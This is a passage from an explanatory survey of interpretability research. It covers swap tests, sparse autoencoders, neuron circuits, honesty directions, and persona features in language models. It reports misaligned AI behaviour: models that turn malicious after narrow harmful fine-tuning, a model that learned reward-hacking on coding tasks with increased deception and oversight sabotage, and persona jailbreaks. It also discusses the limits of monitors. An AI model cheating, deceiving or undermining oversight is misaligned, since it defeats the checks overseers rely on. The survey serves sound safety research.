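For the base (1, 2, 3), *u* is 6 and *v* is 0, which the map translates into 3 and 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), *u* is 15 and *v* is 3, which become 9 and 6. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's 9 gives 9 and 3, which translate back to *u* = 12 and *v* = 6. The output is 12, as the wrong algorithm predicts. The prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs, because the map uses the idle unit, *v*, to calculate the new value of the active unit, *u*.

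Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something like this is always possible if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as with all finite texts.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer can produce any of the possible outputs.
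- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task passes the swap test. Because no information is lost, a powerful enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are realistic. They show, for example, that untrained transformers almost certainly lose no information if we ignore rounding.

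They also trained such maps for an algorithm that works out the order of the names and then picks one, again using sentences in which one person gives something to another. In Pythia, a family of open language models, only the two largest models they tested had learned this task. With complicated maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched the largest model, which had 410 million weights, almost perfectly at every stage of training, although that model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Complicated maps can therefore match the algorithm to a model that cannot do the task, much as the bad saliency maps highlighted the bird.

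### Three explanations of the same networks

Small networks that learn arithmetic should be the easiest to explain, since mathematicians understand the task completely. In one such task, the network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call this a group operation.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks use matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each shuffle has a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer.

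Their evidence was good. The network's input and output tables consisted almost entirely of the predicted matrices, and the researchers could read the product from the hidden neurons. The explanation accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and keeping only that part reduced the network's loss by 70%. Removing the parts that the explanation relied on ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm and often improved it.

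Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and found a different algorithm. They noticed that the input to each neuron took only a few distinct values. Suppose a neuron checks whether the fifth card ends up first. The first shuffle moves the fifth card to some place, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on whether that place is the first, second, third, fourth or fifth. The second shuffle brings some card to the front, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on where that card was. If both places are the same, the two numbers cancel, and the fifth card does end up first. There are 25 combinations of a card and a final place, and together they identify the combined shuffle. (Each neuron cuts off negative sums, so the network needs extra neurons to tell a negative sum from zero.)

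Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions. They worked hard to understand why the two studies disagreed, and wrote that even in this case it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier studies had missed. The relevant matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves. For five cards, the set can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron's inputs take so few values because each input depends only on where one of the points goes. Both earlier explanations had described part of the same mechanism.

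Wu and colleagues checked their explanation by using it to prove how accurate each network is. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, calculated how far ahead the right answer scores in it, and then proved a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ. For example, if the right answer scores 5 in the idealised network and the runner-up scores 2, and no real score differs by more than 1, the right answer still wins by at least 4 to 3. If the scores could differ by 2, the proof would fail. A wrong explanation may therefore give a weak guarantee, but the guarantee will still be true.

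The proofs based on the third explanation ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network. This makes the third explanation the best supported, but for more than half of the networks it still leaves out something that matters to the proof.

### Ways to narrow the field

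An obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which can only stretch, rotate and add activations. In their own experiment, linear maps matched almost perfectly only once the largest model was fully trained, and they tracked its actual skill much more closely than the complicated maps did. But this restriction assumes that models store concepts as directions, and researchers have found exceptions. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, and the misleading map for the second tiny adder was linear. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a better match justifies. Researchers who used probes debated the same question years ago and never settled it.

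A partial remedy is to repeat Adebayo's check by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map fits the copy equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. This check would have exposed the complicated maps in Pythia, but not the map in the adder, which depends on an accident of that network's weights.

Testing explanations on new inputs is probably the best single safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting the map and for testing it, their complicated map failed. A true account of how a model keeps track of names should also work for names that weren't used to fit it. But the inputs have to differ in a relevant way, because the same sort of map did well on new sentences with familiar names. Some rival explanations also agree on every input. XOR has only four inputs, apart from noise, so no further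 test of its outputs could decide between the recipes.

Preferring simpler explanations does not always tell us which one is true. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more neuron. The simplest circuit can also be the wrong choice. GPT-2's three-connection circuit gets about one sentence in eight wrong, although the full model gets them all right.

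Perhaps several explanations can be true at once, at different levels, as Williams and colleagues hold. For the Dallas question, "it finds the state, then the capital" and the circuit diagram are both true. But this does not explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

Even so, they do not insist on a single answer. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions, and they do not worry about which is true. When critics warned that distributed alignment search can work through pathways that are normally dormant, as in the second adder, its defenders replied partly that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence of a tool for steering, but it is not enough for debugging, where developers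 need to know whether the model was scheming or confused.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is exactly one true explanation, given by the model's own internal steps. The results on XOR and GPT-2 are consistent with this view, but they show that the usual tests often cannot identify the true explanation.

Researchers could also avoid the search by choosing the algorithm first and training the network to follow it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by including swaps in training, so that the network learns to respond to them as the algorithm would. But this requires knowing the algorithm beforehand, and nobody knows one for most of what language models do.

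### Explaining a stand-in

When a circuit study uses a stand-in network, as the Dallas study did, even a perfect explanation of the stand-in is true of the original only if both work in the same way. If both networks added *x*, *y* and *z*, but the stand-in added *x* and *y* first while the original added *y* and *z* first, their totals would always agree, and only a swap made in both networks would reveal the difference.

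This is why the tests that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself are much better evidence than their diagram. But the tests support only the links the researchers tested, not the whole diagram. A stand-in can also be accurate on ordinary text but wrong on rare inputs, where an auditor would most want to rely on it. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such stand-ins among the field's open problems.

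Wu and colleagues have the most rigorous answer so far. Their idealised network is also a stand-in, but it has the same layout as the original, and they calculate a firm limit on how far the two can differ. The method suits a network with one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs, but nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model.

Researchers also use small models as stand-ins for large ones, in the hope that both work alike. Chughtai and colleagues chose the shuffling task partly to find out whether networks that learn the same task learn the same solution. They report that all the networks used the same general method but differed in which sets of matrices they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Some of these differences came only from the weights' random starting values. Researchers who have explained one network would therefore have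 to check the explanation again on a second network, even if it had the same design and task.

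## Which low-level units should an explanation use?

Before researchers swap activations or search for a circuit, they have to decide what counts as a part of the network. Neurons are the obvious choice, but since 2023 most researchers who study language models at this level of detail have used learned features instead. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

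### Why researchers left neurons

The standard example of a confusing neuron is one in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detector, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used this neuron, and one in a small language model that was active in many unrelated contexts, to argue that neurons are not natural units for people to understand.

Superposition would explain such neurons. Written as the activations of two neurons, three features 120 degrees apart are:

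$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first neuron is positive for A and negative for B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C, so neither represents a single feature. The features interfere with each other less often when they are rarer. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on together in about 1% of the inputs where any is on, compared with 57% if each is on for half of inputs.

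A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition, though. A network can represent two features as perpendicular directions in two neurons, without superposition. If those directions happen to be diagonal, such as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features.

### What an SAE is trained to do

An SAE tries to recover directions such as A, B and C from the activations alone. It computes a strength $z_i$ for each feature, then adds up the features' directions $d_i$ to rebuild the activations $h$:

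$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the SAE learns $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions. The basic training objective, as before, is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because there are more features than neurons, there are infinitely many ways to make the first term, the squared error, small. The second term therefore penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

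The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. If one feature is present at strength $a$, the SAE minimizes its loss by outputting $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as zero.

### Four faults

Researchers choose the penalty $\lambda$, which is not part of the model, yet it affects which features they find. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, and both are on at strength 1 when it processes "short". An SAE with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations at a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that already includes "begins with S", while the general feature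 stays off for that word. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who tested the general feature on "snake" and "sofa" would label it "begins with S" and have no reason to suspect that it misses "short". A feature labelled "deception" could miss a common kind of deception in the same way.

The same saving leads to splitting, in which a longer list replaces one general feature with several specific ones. A list of 1,000 features might have one for cars, while a list of 16,000 might have separate ones for taxis, vans and racing cars. All of these features can describe something real in the activations, but the number of concepts counted in the model depends on the list length somebody chooses.

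Barez and colleagues list both faults among the ways SAEs fail, along with instability between training runs. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features matched between runs. The others may still be real, since each run can find different real features. But a developer who has checked every feature from one run has not checked every feature the same method could find, which is a problem for enumerative safety.

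SAEs can also find neat features in networks that have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance matches.

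SAEs can find readable features even in untrained language models, and one likely cause is the text itself. An untrained model gives each token its own random list of numbers. If the lists have 1,000 numbers, the overlap between two of them is typically about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The direction for "Dallas" therefore barely overlaps with those of most other tokens, and an SAE can learn a "Dallas" feature before the model has learned anything about Dallas. Some features of trained models clearly reflect what the model learned, but a readable label is not enough to identify them.

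SAEs also leave out part of the activations, as the GPT-4 study found with a single layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that studying circuits of SAE features requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which may do more damage. The features can still be useful, since swapping "Texas" for "California" changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer. But their number, boundaries and identity depend so much on the second network that it is hard to call them the model's own units.

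### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems. Finding them doesn't require training a second network, and using them leaves no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits of neurons have to be larger than circuits of SAE features.

They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, and a test of grammar. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Harder sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the right choice. They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, fixed the others at their average activations, and tried 40 new pairs. With $m$ as the right verb's lead over the wrong one, they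 measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{nothing}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{nothing}}}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. For example, if "are" leads by 6 points in the full model, 0 with nothing and 5.7 in the circuit, the circuit scores 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons at their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

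About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. SAE circuits were no smaller. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, which Arora and colleagues attribute mostly to where those studies measured. An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into the list it adds to the residual stream, and the earlier studies had used this mixed list to represent neurons. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference.

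The team also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found using features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

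Two different models, studied through two kinds of unit, gave very similar diagrams, which is encouraging. But anyone who picks 23 readable neurons out of 257, with a published diagram at hand, is fairly likely to find what the diagram shows. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the model's answer, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

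### Is the cat-and-car neuron confused?

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread its original evidence, which he helped collect. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

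He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he judges that 99 to 100% of those in the new version are. He then trained versions that differed 300-fold in size. If superposition were responsible for uninterpretable neurons, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, he found that the small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind. This looks like splitting in an SAE, except that the researcher chooses an SAE's size, while the size of the network is part of what is being explained.

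Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have strong negative as well as positive activations, and he counts each neuron's two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

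Newer models and better tools probably explain part of this large change, but so does the way of counting. A neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles counts as two clean units. Cammarata also treats a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself" as having one job, because each use grew out of the one before, though a chain like that could connect almost any two things. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

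Other researchers are unconvinced. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor*. Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's numbers, since one can know what each unit means without understanding how the units work together.

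A better test than counting a neuron's jobs is whether a short description predicts what it will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is rather easy, because random text is seldom related to a neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted token by token from its description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons are truly mixed, and report a Colorado neuron with a rare second use for "tornado".

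### What a neuron reads and what it writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines neurons by their outputs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The study interprets that vector with the J-lens, a technique that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced in July. The J-lens measures how small changes to the residual stream at one layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. Applied to a neuron's vector, it gives a list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to output.

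One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The John neuron still responds to unrelated texts, which is consistent with the earlier finding about neurons. What it writes is more useful for explaining why the model said "John", but what it reads matters more for a password-cracking monitor, and this neuron would cause false alarms on discussions of the Bible. The J-lens also expresses every vector in words, so it may poorly describe a neuron whose effect is not to promote any word.

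Shone and Dunlap answer two further objections to using neurons as units of explanation. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, although researchers had thought that a direction's meaning changes from layer to layer. They also confirmed that each fact is spread across many neurons, since a model usually keeps giving the right answer until they change many of its neurons. But most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

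### Clean neurons, and too many of them

Even perfectly readable neurons might be too numerous to help. Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

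Only 200 neurons were enough for grammar because that question was narrower. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine whether the model picks "is" or "are", with everything else set to its average, while the 286,000 have to support the model's whole prediction of the next token. A small circuit can be enough for a narrow question even in a network where nearly every prediction involves a huge number of neurons.

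The new results are also compatible with superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it there, where the need to compress is much greater, but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 neurons all write to the stream's lists of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and many must overlap. The stream also has no equivalent of neurons, because the next layer can read it along any direction. The case for SAEs may therefore be strongest in the stream, even if they turn out to be unnecessary inside the MLPs.

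### Pieces of weights

Neurons and features both describe activations, which show what a model represents at a given moment but only indirectly how it got there. We can also split up the weights, which do the computing. In the simplest case, each piece of a weight matrix reads one direction and writes another. For example, a matrix could be the sum of two pieces, one that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" and one that reads "Cleveland" and writes "Ohio". When the input mentions only Dallas, removing the Cleveland piece should not change the output.

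Goodfire's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is designed to find simple pieces that together reproduce a model's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The adversarial part makes the test stricter by searching for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most harm, and requiring the model to keep working without them. This should catch a piece that only seemed unnecessary because another piece made up for its removal.

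VPD also works on attention, which SAEs have struggled with, and can find algorithms that several attention heads carry out together. The researchers could edit the model's behaviour by changing these pieces, without any training. Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, which counts against the idea that MLPs contain many more mechanisms than neurons. But the model had only 67 million weights, about 120 times fewer than Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers also still have to define what makes a piece "simple", much as they have to choose λ for an SAE.

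### Shapes

Some things a model represents need more than one direction. Suppose a model stores the hours of a clock as 12 points on a circle, with 2 o'clock at (0.5, 0.87) and 10 o'clock at (0.5, −0.87). The first number is the same for both, so you need both numbers to tell the hours apart. Adding three hours is a quarter turn, wherever you start. The small transformer that learned modular addition used sine and cosine waves in much this way.

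An SAE could give each hour its own feature, and every label would be correct. But the list of features would not show that 11 is next to 12, and it would turn one rule, the quarter turn, into 12 separate facts. With more features, the SAE might split the hours into half-hours and minutes, and this splitting has no natural end when the features represent a continuous curve.

An October 2025 paper in Anthropic's interpretability series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found geometric structure of this general kind behind a language model's performance on a counting task. In *Don’t Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath explained why they were moving from SAEs to such structures. By November, McGrath was also one of the researchers arguing for neurons. The two views can be compatible, since each neuron in a group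 can respond to one stretch of a curve, but then a neuron's description is incomplete without its neighbours.

### How to compare units

The fairest way to compare kinds of unit would be to explain the same behaviour in the same model with each kind, then measure how much description each explanation needs to reach the same faithfulness. That measure must include the length of the units' descriptions and the connections between units, as well as the number of units. Otherwise, someone could define one unit as "everything the model does to choose the verb" and get a circuit of size one. Few circuit studies had included neurons in their comparisons, and Arora and colleagues recommend that every new method for learning features be compared with neurons at least.

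Descriptions should also be tested on near misses instead of random text. A "Colorado" neuron should not activate for Utah, and a description that mentions only Colorado should score lower if the neuron responds to "tornado". The units should also score worse in an untrained copy of the model. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every finding against an explicit alternative of this sort and to report how uncertain it is. Nobody has yet run all of these tests on neurons, SAE features, pieces of weights and shapes in one large model. The inneratom-ai researchers plan to start with labels, by checking Cammarata's figure of 90%.

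No single kind of unit is probably best for every part of a model. Neurons are the strongest candidate inside MLPs, where each one passes through its own nonlinear step. The residual stream has no neurons, and an algorithm spread over several attention heads may be easiest to see in the weights. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) thinks the problem is deeper, because researchers treat the question of where one circuit ends and another begins as a technical detail when it is the main thing they are confused about.

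## Do higher-level explanations serve safety better?

Researchers have not agreed on which small parts of a model to explain, and most safety questions aren't about small parts. Developers want to know whether a model is lying, or what sort of character it is playing. Researchers using top-down methods start from a concept such as honesty and look for activation patterns that correspond to it, without first working out what each neuron or feature does.

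### Computing a direction for honesty

The best-known top-down approach is representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks, a co-author of that paper, and Hiscott later argued that people should study complex systems from the top down. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading, which locates a concept in the model's activations, and control, which changes the activations to alter behaviour.

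Zou and colleagues looked for honesty in a chat model's activations by running the model twice on each true statement, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They then subtracted one run's activations from the other's. Both runs use the same statement, so its subject mostly cancels out, and what remains should reflect the difference between honesty and dishonesty.

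Suppose that a model's activations consist of only two numbers:

| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to be dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | (5, 1) | (1, −1) | (4, 2) |
| "Ice is frozen water" | (2, 6) | (0, 2) | (2, 4) |

We scale the average difference, (3, 3), to length 1, which gives $v$ = (0.71, 0.71). To score an activation $h$ for honesty, we multiply each number in $h$ by the matching number in $v$ and add the results, written $h \cdot v$. The honest runs score 4.2 and 5.7 and the dishonest ones 0 and 1.4, so a threshold of 2.8 separates them. A new answer with activations (1, 2) scores 2.1, which is below the threshold, so we would flag it. Adding $2v$ to its activations raises the score to 4.1. If the model uses this direction, its answer should also become more honest.

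Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. PCA first subtracts the points' average, which here would remove the difference we are looking for, so they reversed the sign of every second difference. After the reversal, the differences in our example are (4, 2) and (−2, −4), and PCA gives (0.71, 0.71), as before. Without it, PCA would give (0.71, −0.71), which does not separate honest runs from dishonest ones.

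In the real experiment, the direction separated new honest runs from dishonest ones more than 90% of the time. Finding such a direction usually takes only 5 to 128 examples.

Zou and colleagues take their reason for working at this level from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists explain thought by neurons and the connections between them, and others by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues think the first approach has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They also argue that researchers can already work on honesty or power-seeking at the level of populations, without a full account of the circuits.

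They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion weights, got 29.9% right under the standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Choosing the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction raised this to as much as 69.8%. Asking the model how truthful each answer was gave 59.2%, which means much of the improvement was possible without looking inside the model. In a version with 13 billion weights, changing the activations raised the standard score from 35.9% to 54.0%, which suggests the model uses at least some of the information the method reads.

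### One character behind unrelated misbehaviour

The best evidence for high-level explanations comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one area unexpectedly behaves badly in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect at OpenAI after training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on the bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

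The same sort of character might give bad car advice and suggest robbing a bank, even though the topics are unrelated. A persona is a stable character that a language model takes on. Wang and colleagues looked for one by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, ranked the features by how much more active they had become, and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They then kept the ten that gave the most control over misalignment.

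The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought their rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal.

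Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains. On their account, making a villain more active is an easy way for the model to get better at giving bad advice, but it also makes the model more likely to give harmful answers on other subjects, such as robbing banks. Some later evidence supports this. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful training and compares them with random ones. This is stronger evidence that the persona is a cause, because a direction found only in a misaligned model might be just an effect of the harmful training.

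The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment test still showed 0%. The test first showed misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, and its only visible problems were increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

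But the explanation that the model "has become a villain" is too simple. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but not give more factually wrong answers, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce wrong answers. No misaligned model's pattern of behaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that the harmful training damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. One proposed test is to repeat the training while preserving how the model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still turned harmful, that damage would not be necessary to make it harmful.

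### Measuring how far a model is from its usual self

Researchers can also look for character traits without waiting for a model to go wrong. *Persona Vectors* (2025), as described by Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, did this in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference in activations as the trait's direction, much as with honesty. It found directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and later for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Movement along these directions predicted how training would change a model's personality, and steering could control the change. The traits are not fully separate, because several can shift together during training.

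*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped characters more broadly in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over up to 1,200 answers per role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the helpful assistant that chat models normally play. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average over the other roles.

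In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, although Lu and colleagues' term for this movement, "persona drift", suggests a gradual change.

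To keep a model near its usual character, they used activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest score allowed. If $\tau$ is 3 and an activation scores 1, the formula adds $2v$, which raises the score to 3. If the activation scores 5, nothing changes. This makes capping gentler than ordinary steering, which adds the same vector whatever the score.

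Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask for a new persona by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% cut is large, but jailbreaks that had worked 80 times out of 100 would still work about 32 times.

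The axis is a useful but crude warning sign. A model's position on it after one message had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the model's rate of harmful answers to the next, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. A model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A developer who monitored only this distance would therefore raise false alarms about harmless characters. None of the three models was among the most capable available, and Lu and colleagues think it is probably wrong to assume that one straight line can represent the assistant.

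### What a model can put into words

A model may represent something without being able to report it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to study this difference, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their lens turns the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

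$J_\ell$ holds the average effects that the lens measures on the final layer. The norm step rescales the result of applying $J_\ell$, and $W_U$ turns it into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those the model is ready to output in many contexts, even if it doesn't output them in this one.

For example, the model continued "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

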